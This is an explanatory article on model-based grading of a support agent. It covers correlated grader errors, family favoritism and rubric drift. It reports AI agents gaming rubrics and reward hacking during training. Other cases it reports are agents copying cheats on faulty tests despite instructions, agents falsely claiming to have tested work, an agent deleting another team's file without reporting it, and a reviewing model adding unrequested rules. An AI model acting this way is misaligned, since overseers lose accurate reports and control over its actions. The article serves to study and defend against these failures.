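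Some mistakes recur across model families, however. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek nearly always repeated the confident errors of a cheap classifier called Jev. When a second model of the same kind was confidently wrong, 86.5% of the graders' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 47.9% expected from how often they gave those wrong answers in comparable cases. Using more reasoning effort or a more expensive grader from the same developer made little difference to the result for Jev.

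Favoritism can't explain this, because no grader was marking its own work. But some of the errors may not be real errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on work with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, every grader will make the same mistakes until somebody adds those conventions to the rubric.

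### Why a panel has fewer votes than members

If graders make the same mistakes, adding more of them provides little new information. Count a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. The average error of $k$ graders is then about as variable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent graders. If the errors are unrelated, $\bar\phi$ is 0 and the panel is worth all $k$ votes. If the graders always make the same errors, $\bar\phi$ is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. For anything in between, the number of votes can never exceed $1/\bar\phi$, however many graders the company adds. With a correlation of 0.4, a panel of three is worth 1.7 votes.

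In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the graders' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Five would already have been equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar graders could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The graders judged how two short sentences relate, a task on which people often disagree, so graders of agents' work may share fewer errors.

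Whether it helps to use a grader from a different model family depends on the task. In that study, graders from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than graders from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 grader setups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single member.

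The formula only measures how much the extra opinions steady the result. It can't correct a mistake that all the graders share, so for the Madrid branch the company should check the dates against an official source or have a program do it. Outside facts can help a grader a great deal. Guerra and colleagues' graders gave high ratings to 73.3% of answers known to be correct when relying on their own knowledge, and to 97.5% when they could see the correct answer.

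### Regard for one's own model family

The third problem arises only if a grader treats related models differently because they are related. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) show in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that some models treat related models differently in settings other than grading. They placed five models in seven simulated workplaces and measured "welfare regard", meaning behavior that looks like consideration for another model as something that can be helped or harmed. Examples include comforting another agent or giving up computing time so that it can work.

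Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own families than for others. Grok 4.3 showed less regard for other Grok models. Averaged across the settings, these differences were at most 13 percentage points.

In one exercise, Claude could give resources to another agent, and the researchers swapped the agents' names. Claude shared in 51% of cases when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The name clearly affected sharing, and the researchers detected no effect from the underlying model.

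Claude's stated reasons usually didn't mention the name. Claude mostly justified sharing as efficient when the other agent appeared to be Claude, and mostly cited the need to focus on its own task when it kept resources from an agent that appeared to be a different model. If a grader behaved the same way, the clinic company couldn't detect the favoritism by reading the grader's explanations.

But the study doesn't show that any model passes bad work from another model in its family, because none of its settings tested whether a model marks work correctly against a criterion. In the closest setting, a model reviewed hostile conversations between agents and could step in. Claude's preference for its own family in that setting didn't hold up when the researchers repeated the test. Claude also showed almost no such preference in two other settings, which accounted for most of Gemini's preference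 for its own family.

The cause is also unknown. A model might identify with its relatives, or it might trust them more because it expects them to reason as it does. Cassel and colleagues see a possible risk that models will help their relatives misbehave, but say that nobody has established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models.

Studies that changed the author's name shown to model graders found little sign that graders favor models from their own family. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name "Claude" raised scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. Gemini gave some texts up to 21 points more under Claude's name, which looks like an effect of reputation. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter's experiment, had Claude and Codex grade 25 pieces of code under randomly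 assigned names and found no meaningful preference for code attributed to the grader's own company.

Newer Claude models also seem to favor transcripts labeled as Claude's less. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, scores from that model and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when the prompt attributed a transcript to Claude. The earlier Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism.

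Hiding the author takes almost no effort, so the clinic company should do it anyway. It should also hide the author in filenames and other metadata, because *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small but detectable bias from author labels in filenames alone.

If the company still suspects favoritism, it can grade 100 failed replies under two names. Suppose the grader accepts 12 only under its own model's name and 3 only under another developer's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the name probably matters. To show deliberate favoring, the company would also need evidence that the grader noticed the faults in those 12 replies. A confused grader can describe a fault and still pass the reply, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Han and Kim's trial, so one such explanation isn't enough. The evidence would be stronger if the grader described the same fault under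 both names and repeatedly failed the reply only under the other developer's.

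## Agents that satisfy the grader without serving the goal

Even a grader that comes from another model family and never sees the author's name can pass work the company doesn't want, because pressure to score well changes how the agent works. Suppose a clinic's reminders have gone out an hour late since the clocks changed. The agent could schedule them an hour earlier instead of correcting the time zone. The test reminder arrives on time, the reply is clear and the case closes the same day, so the work scores 14/14. When the clocks change back, the reminders will go out an hour early and the clinic will complain again.

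The grader scored the work correctly, because the work meets every criterion. The rubric gives points for closing cases within two days but none for preventing repeat faults.

### Rewarding what the company can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem for human workers in 1991. Their multitask argument is that when an employer can measure only part of a job, paying for that part draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

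In a simple version, a worker puts effort $e_1$ into closing cases quickly and $e_2$ into preventing repeat faults, and earns a bonus $b$ for each unit of $e_1$. If both kinds of work are equally tiring, the worker's payoff is

$$b\,e_1 - C(e_1+e_2)$$

where $C$ is the cost of the total effort. Moving an hour from prevention to closing cases raises the bonus and leaves the cost unchanged, so the worker stops doing prevention altogether. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and may divide the time as the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom therefore conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when the employer can't measure an important part of the job.

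An AI agent has a limited number of steps per case, even though it doesn't get tired or want a bonus. The argument applies if prevention uses steps that could earn points elsewhere and the company uses the scores in a way that makes high-scoring behavior more common. If correcting the time zone takes no more steps than the shortcut, the two aims don't conflict.

Suppose a quick agent closes 95 of 100 cases within two days, but 30 of the faults return. A thorough agent closes 85 in time, and 5 return. If each returning fault opens a new case that the agent closes in time, the quick agent's on-time rate is 125 out of 130 (96%) and the thorough agent's is 90 out of 105 (86%). The repeat cases would also lower the quick agent's median wait in the help-desk records. To keep returning faults from improving an agent's scores, the company should attach repeat cases to the original and count the wait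 from the first report to the fix that lasted.

Pressure to score well can come from sending work back until the grader accepts it, choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts, or training a model on the scores.

### Sending work back until the grader accepts it

Every round of a revision loop gives a bad reply another chance to pass. If the grader accepts a given failure with probability $f$ and its errors are independent, an unrepaired failure passes within $k$ gradings with probability

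$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If $f$ is 0.20, it passes at least one of three gradings 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and at least one of 20 gradings 99% of the time. Anthropic's Outcomes feature caps gradings at three by default and allows a maximum of 20.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions, all invented.

| How the grader errs | One grading | Two | Three |
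|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats its first verdict every time | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It accepts a fifth of failures 80% of the time and the rest 5% of the time | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Its errors are independent | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Feedback helps the agent, so the rate rises to 35% and then 50% | 20% | 48% | 74% |

Feedback can help an agent pass without improving its work. If the grader fails the reply for not showing that the reminders work, the agent can add "I have tested the reminders" without testing anything. The company can measure the effect of repeated grading alone by grading 100 labeled failures three times each, unchanged, and counting how many pass at least once. To measure the effect of feedback as well, it has to let the agent revise the failures between gradings and have staff label the revised versions.

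The loop is still worth having if the agent repairs its work. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 replies were good, and 87% of the replies the grader accepted were good. If the agent only resubmits rejected replies unchanged, three rounds of grading with independent errors accept all 60 good replies and about 20 bad ones, so the share of accepted replies that are good falls to 75%. But if the agent repairs half of the rejected bad replies after each round without spoiling any good ones, the company gets about 82 good replies and 12 bad ones, and the share stays at 87%.

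The company should draw its audit sample from the agent's final replies, because a false acceptance rate of 20% on first drafts is weak evidence of the rate for work that has been graded three times.

### Choosing the best-scored attempt

The company could instead have the agent handle each case eight times in test copies of the account and use the attempt with the highest score. This does the most damage on the hardest cases, those the agent can't solve. All eight attempts fail, but the grader accepts at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸) if its errors are independent.

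With a numerical score, choosing the best attempt also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose each score is the attempt's true quality plus an unrelated grading error, and both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. On average, the share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If the attempts' true quality and the grader's error each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of eight attempts scores about 10 points above the average attempt but is only about 5 points better.

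Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts can do harm when the rubric leaves something out. Suppose 30% of attempts use the shortcut and always get full marks. The other 70% correct the time zone but get full marks only half the time, because they sometimes finish late. If the company uses one attempt per case, 30% of clinics get the shortcut. If it makes eight attempts per case and picks among the top-scoring ones, about 46% of clinics get the shortcut.

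### Training on the score

Training applies this kind of selection over many attempts and changes the model itself. Most companies won't train their own support agent, but they may buy a model whose developer trained it this way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that production systems such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 increasingly use rubric-like criteria in training.

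Shan and Shao describe three ways a model can satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its intent. It can pad its answers to seem complete, sacrifice one quality for another (for example, by refusing reasonable requests to seem safe), or repeat the rubric's keywords without doing the work. A support agent might likewise escalate easy cases to avoid the risk of exposing patient data. They regard over-optimization in general as an established finding, but they call their account of how models exploit a criterion's wording a synthesis of the literature.

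Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. They counted a verdict as wrong if three leading models from different families all rejected it.

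When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions during training, its share of wrong verdicts rose from 39% to 65%. GPT-OSS-120B's share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, which is another reason to split such criteria.

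The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so watching it would not have revealed the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by planting known biases in a grader so they can see when a model starts to exploit them. With an ordinary grader, nobody knows all the biases in advance.

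A better grader doesn't help with requirements missing from the rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger grader, model judges rated its answers above the untrained model's only if they were judging by the rubric. Judges without the rubric rated them lower. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger split after training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score on case-specific criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctors' criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both withheld criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

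The paper's explanation resembles the multitask argument. In a weighted sum, a correct decision about urgency can earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, though the decision is much harder. Pressure to score well can therefore draw effort away from hard criteria even when they are in the rubric. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered about a third of the loss.

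They could also see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The clinic company could run the same test on 20 good cases, for example by replacing a proper fix with the shortcut, and see whether the score falls.

Training on a rubric doesn't always make a model worse. On writing tasks, two model judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. Both studies trained small models on single answers, so the size of the effect on a large agent is unknown.

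### Cheats that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up a trick from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated anyway. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

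The word "accepted" encouraged copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still cheated, probably because the record still showed them code that passed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A cheat can therefore spread even after a good grader rejects it, if other agents can read the rejected work.

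An accepted cheat had less effect on later work when a fresh agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, respectively. The clinic company should therefore start each case in a new conversation and have staff check any past reply before agents can use it as an example.

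Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat. Honest agents could not pass. The nearest equivalent at the clinic company is a criterion that good work can't meet, such as one that requires a successful test reminder for a clinic that has switched reminders off. The agent needs a way to report such a criterion without losing points.

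Results also varied widely between models. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the test.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models by the share of runs in which their agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the figure was 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still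 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little. The gap between 4% and 50% is a good reason to prefer one model over another, though the clinic company should still test its choice on its own cases. A low cheating rate also doesn't rule out neglect, because an agent can follow every rule and still leave a fault likely to return if neither its instructions nor its score covers repeat faults.

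### Repairing a rubric that bad work can pass

A company can look for these gaps before the agent finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that automates the search. One model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion despite a serious flaw. The grader checks that the answer passes, and a separate judge checks that the flaw is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

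In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model only described possible flaws without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%, so a company is better off testing its rubric on actual bad work. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on average in one set of tests, which suggests that the gain came from better criteria.

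The clinic company already has an attack to use, the reply that moves the reminders an hour earlier. It can repair the rubric by requiring that the agent correct the setting that caused the fault, with the account settings as evidence. The method takes several rounds of model calls per rubric, which is little for a company that reuses one rubric thousands of times. A more serious problem is that a mistaken judge can add a bad criterion, so staff should approve each change. The researchers tested RubricArmor only on single answers, where a flaw is easier to construct than in a long trajectory.

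### Defenses and what they cost

The company can withhold some grading criteria from the agent and its feedback. It should still tell the agent everything it wants, including that a fix should last, and hide only how it checks. If the score on the visible criteria rises from 80% to 92% over several versions while the score on the withheld ones falls from 78% to 71%, the agent is probably learning the rubric at the expense of the goal. Vaid similarly recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

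Withheld criteria take staff time to write and check, and the agent can't use them to improve its work. They also become less reliable if engineers keep choosing versions by the withheld score, because that can favor versions that meet the criteria without serving the goal. The company then needs new criteria.

Checking the real outcome is harder to game, but it can be slow. The shortcut doesn't fail until the clocks change, which may be six months away. A fault can also return because somebody at the clinic changed a setting. For this fault, the company could build a test copy of the account, move its clock past the next change and send a reminder. This would give a result in minutes, but it would take engineering work and cover only faults somebody thought to simulate.

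Random human audits can find tricks that nobody anticipated. If a trick affects a share $s$ of cases, an audit of $n$ random cases includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. For a trick in 2% of cases, auditing 100 cases gives an 87% chance and takes 20 hours at 12 minutes per case. The staff also have to recognize the trick, which means inspecting the account as well as the reply. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspection and model judges can be unreliable at this, and instead builds cheats into the tasks that software can detect. The clinic company could put a tempting shortcut in a test account and log whether the agent takes it.

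Finally, a separate grader can score the finished work once, without sending feedback to the agent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger grader from another family in this way to measure how far a training grader overrates a model's answers, but notes that the stronger grader isn't ground truth. If the clinic company's final grader also accepts 20% of failures, and its errors are unrelated to the first grader's, the chance that an unrepaired failure gets through falls from 49% to about 10%. If it instead accepts 60% of the failures that got past the first grader, the chance is 29%. The final grader should read the goals document as well as the rubric, because a second grader with the same rubric would approve the same shortcut.

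This adds one more round of grading per case, plus the time to deal with rejections. Of the 82 good and 12 bad replies that the loop delivered in the earlier example, a final grader with a 10% false rejection rate and errors unrelated to those of the loop's grader would reject about 8 good ones and 10 bad ones. Checking those 18 would take staff nearly four hours for every 100 cases. If the company saved that time by sending the rejected replies back to the agent with the final grader's reasons, the final grading would become another round of the loop.

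## Keeping scores comparable when the goals document changes

Fixing a rubric also changes what its scores mean. Once the clinic company requires the agent to correct the setting that caused a fault, a reply that only moves the reminders an hour earlier no longer earns full marks. If the agent keeps using that shortcut, its average score falls, and anyone who sees only the chart will think the agent has become worse.

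Jing (2026) argues in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that an evaluation is valid only for the materials, tasks, criteria and permitted inferences that the evaluators fixed for it. A series of scores can therefore show whether the agent's work is improving, but only while the goals, rubric and grader stay the same. These rarely stay the same for long, because managers change priorities, staff repair faulty criteria, and developers replace the grading models. The cases can also get easier or harder.

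### Why people revise criteria after seeing the work

People often don't know what they want from a system until they have read some of its output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write tests for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most were. One of those two gave some output a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

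The researchers called this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would have ended it, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show how long criteria keep drifting in a company.

Adding a criterion after seeing a new fault is usually an improvement. Relaxing one because the agent often fails it is riskier, since the score then rises without the work getting better. The clinic company can check such a change against its goals document. If staff want to allow one unexplained technical term per reply because the agent nearly always uses one, they should first show that a receptionist can still act on the reply without help, as line 3 requires.

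### Splitting a change in the score

Suppose the managers add a fifth line to the goals document on 1 October: "Keep the cost of each case under $3." The company adds a criterion worth 4 points, which a program checks against billing records. In the same week, it installs a new version of the agent and a new grading model. The average score falls from 78 in September to 70 in October. To find out why, the company grades October's work again with the old rubric and the old grader. (These figures are invented too.)

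| Work | Rubric | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Old | Old | 78 |
| October | Old | Old | 82 |
| October | New | Old | 72 |
| October | New | New | 70 |

Let $S_{wrg}$ be the score for a given combination of work, rubric and grader, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The total change is then

$$S_{111}-S_{000} = (S_{100}-S_{000}) + (S_{110}-S_{100}) + (S_{111}-S_{110})$$

or 4 − 10 − 2 = −8. The agent contributed +4, the document −10 and the grader −2. By the old standard, the agent improved.

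The split depends on the order in which the company makes the changes. If it first grades September's work under the new rubric with the old grader, the score is 66. The change in the document then accounts for −12 points, the agent for +6 (from 66 to 72) and the grader again for −2.

Both splits are correct. They differ because the new agent is also cheaper, and only the new rubric has a criterion for cost. In this example, 24% of September's cases and 37% of October's met that criterion. The old rubric had 14 points and the new one has 18, so, leaving aside caps and criteria that don't apply, the agent's gain under the new rubric is

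$$4 \times \frac{14}{18} + 13 \times \frac{4}{18} = 6$$

The +4 measures how much the agent improved at what managers asked of it in September, and the +6 measures how much it improved at what they want now. Averaging the two orders gives +5, −11 and −2, which is a fair summary if they need a single split.

The grader's share can also change with the order. Because a program checks the cost, the new grader's strictness affects only the other 14 points, and it would have lowered the score by about 2.6 points under the old rubric. To average over every order, the company would need scores for all eight combinations of work, rubric and grader.

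The agent's share is also the least certain of the three. The company measures the effects of the document and the grader by grading the same work twice, so differences between cases largely cancel out. It measures the agent's effect by comparing different cases from two months. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the company grades 100 replies from each month, the 95% interval for the agent's +4 runs from about −1.5 to +9.5. With 400 from each month, it runs from about +1.2 to +6.8. Easier cases in October would also inflate the agent's estimated effect, unless both versions of the agent handle the same cases. Regrading with the old grader doesn't remove errors that the grader makes only on the new agent's work.

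None of this is possible if the old grader is no longer available. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to one of twelve graders partway through the study because the provider had classed it as a legacy model. The company should therefore grade a batch with both graders before it switches.

### Changed goals and changed wording

An edit changes a criterion's meaning if somebody who understands what the company wants would give at least one reply a different verdict under the new text. Replacing "no unexplained technical terms" with "explains every technical term" probably changes no verdicts. Adding that "time zone" doesn't count as a technical term changes some verdicts, although the company's goals are the same. The line about cost is a new goal. Changing the weights can also express new priorities, even though every verdict stays the same.

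Graders don't reliably follow these distinctions, and a change of wording alone can affect their scores. When Sunkavalli had eleven models score English essays with a paraphrased rubric, the models' order from strictest to most lenient changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original order). For Portuguese essays, the order hardly changed (0.89).

Reversing the meaning of a criterion can also have too little effect on a grader's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs in their Gemma condition and 32.2% in their Llama condition. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, though probably not most of them. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and may not have reversed them all correctly, and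 a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite, for example by neither recommending a drug nor warning against it.

After any edit, the clinic company can test the grader on ten replies whose verdicts should change and ten whose verdicts shouldn't. People need to decide which replies go in each group, because Han and Kim found that rewording a rubric without human labels can make graders agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts.

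School and university testing has long had a similar problem. Liu and Dorans (2013) distinguish between unavoidable deviations from a test's specification and planned changes to the specification, and describe a way to check whether scores remain equivalent after a planned change. The Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* recommends a new score scale and new performance standards when a test's content or design changes significantly, but describes minor changes as harder to judge. For example, cutting ten questions evenly across a test arguably leaves it measuring the same thing, but removing a whole category that has its own reported score may not.

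By this standard, the clinic company needs a new pass mark as well as a new criterion. A reply that fails both wording criteria used to score 9/14 (64%) and pass. It now scores 13/18 (72%) if the case was cheap and 9/18 (50%) if it wasn't. If the pass mark stays at 60%, the cost of a case will determine whether the company sends a confusing reply, even though nobody decided that it should.

The company can adjust October's score for the stricter grader by adding 2 points, because both graders were applying the same rubric. It should check that the adjustment is about right for each main type of case, since the new grader may give lower scores only to long replies. It shouldn't add another 10 or 12 points for the new document, because September's work scored 78 by one standard and 66 by another, and neither figure is a mistake.

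### When the grader changes

A new version of a grading model can shift scores substantially. Sunkavalli had successive versions score the same 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

| Change of grader | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
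| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

An organization that checked only the correlation would have seen almost no change, even when the average score fell by 133 points. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. This comparison needs no human labels, though they are needed to tell which version scores more like people. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays, the false 133-point drop disappeared on average, but a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

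If the difference between the scores that the clinic company's two graders give a single reply has a standard deviation of 10 points, the company needs to grade about 200 replies with both graders to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift.

Changing the grader may matter less when the criteria are narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models graded security reports. With yes-or-no criteria, they passed nearly the same share of the correct reports. When they rated the reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. All three graders came from one developer, so graders from different families may differ more even on narrow criteria.

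### Finding out whether the agent or the grader changed

Sometimes a developer updates a model without telling its customers, and a company sees only that scores have fallen. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li describes a way to tell whether the system or the grader caused the drop. One statistical test checks for a drop in scores on current work. A second tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels on the anchor set, with the grader rescoring one anchor item after every five new cases.

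Li rescales that gap as $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, where $y$ is the grader's score and $h$ is the human label, both between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the average gap before monitoring starts. Evidence that the grader has become stricter then builds up as

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(q-g_i)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier observations. $W$ starts at 1. If the grader hasn't changed, the chance that $W$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often the company looks. With five criteria and a test in each direction (stricter and more lenient), an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. If $q$ is 0.5, every new gap is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 1, then $W$ grows by 10% per observation and passes 100 at the 49th, after about 245 cases.

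Repeating an ordinary significance test on the most recent results is much less safe. In Li's experiments with chatbot answers, this common practice raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of cases after the alarm on current work, the method attributes the problem to the grader. If only the alarm on current work has sounded by then, the method attributes the problem to the system. Li calls this waiting period a guard window.

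The table shows how often the method wrongly found the system at fault after Li gave the grader a stricter prompt. Each figure is out of 120 runs, and the quality of the work also fell in half of those runs.

| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 29 | 5 |
| 150 cases | 18 | 1 |
| 300 cases | 10 | 0 |

The stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries than on chatbot answers, so the anchor alarm went off sooner on summaries. On chatbot answers, the alarm typically went off after 370 cases, which would be five or six days at the clinic company if it handles 2,000 cases a month.

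These results depend on a large anchor set, and Li used 200 items. One simulation changed the grader and used a 50-case window, 50 anchor items and one regrading every 20 cases. On chatbot answers, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 98 of 120 runs, because the alarm on current work went off long before the anchor alarm. A company acting on this result would have rolled back a healthy agent.

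Li also replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never misattributed it to a change in the system. But Li acknowledges that the test on current work checks only for drops in scores, so a more lenient grader was very unlikely to trigger it.

If the agent and the grader get worse at the same time, the method detects only the grader's decline. The company has to regrade stored work to find how much each contributed to the change in scores. The method also assumes that the human labels still match the right standard. Suppose the clinic company adds the cost criterion to its rubric but keeps the overall labels from September. The new total would disagree with those labels on many expensive cases, which could trigger the anchor alarm even though nobody had changed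 the grading model.

Shan and Shao propose a simpler measure of whether the application of a criterion has drifted while its wording stayed the same. On a fixed set of responses,

$$\text{Drift}(c,t) = 1-\text{corr}(s_t,s_0)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores for criterion $c$ at the start and at time $t$. Suppose the grader first passes 80 of 100 fixed replies. Later it passes 72 of those 80 and still fails the other 20. The correlation is 0.80, so the drift is 0.20.

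Shan and Shao name three causes of drift: the model being graded starts to produce different responses, it learns to exploit the wording, or the evaluator changes. But if the responses are fixed, only a change in the evaluator can change the formula's result. Like any correlation, the formula misses a uniform shift in scores, so a company should also track the average score. Shan and Shao say the measure still needs testing and recommend setting the alarm level relative to the first results instead of using one threshold everywhere.

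### Accepting rubric edits one at a time

Asking a model to review a rubric for ambiguity and gaps can make the rubric fail correct work. Asgari and colleagues built 12 synthetic cloud systems with planted security weaknesses and prepared correct and flawed reports on each. A report passed only if it met every criterion. Under their hand-written criteria, 97.2% of the correct reports passed. After four rounds of revision by Claude Opus 5.5, 5.6% passed in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because Opus had added requirements that were never part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses.

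A second rubric drifted in the opposite direction. A model had revised it using 36 labeled reports, and one of its criteria failed any report that omitted a real weakness. Opus deleted that criterion for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Of the 186 criteria that models deleted across all the revision runs, 78 had each been the only one to catch a particular flawed report, while just 2 had helped to fail a correct one.

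Having a model test its own rubric didn't reveal such problems. In one trial, a model wrote 72 test reports and an intended verdict for each, and the grader matched at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. The rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports, because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard. One revision using the 36 labeled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed to more than 80%.

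Asgari and colleagues decide which edits to accept using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. The calculation is simple when a reply has to meet every criterion. If the reply fails $k$ criteria, each of those gets a share of $1/k$, which counts as credit if the reply was bad and as blame if it was good.

Suppose the clinic company used this all-or-nothing rule, and a model proposed two edits. One would delete the criterion about technical terms on the grounds that it is vague. The other would add a criterion for the new cost goal, "The agent makes no more than 20 tool calls." Staff have labeled four replies under the new document.

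| Reply | Staff's label | Criteria it fails | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Technical terms | 1 |
| 2 | Bad | The fix works; receptionist's steps | 1/2 |
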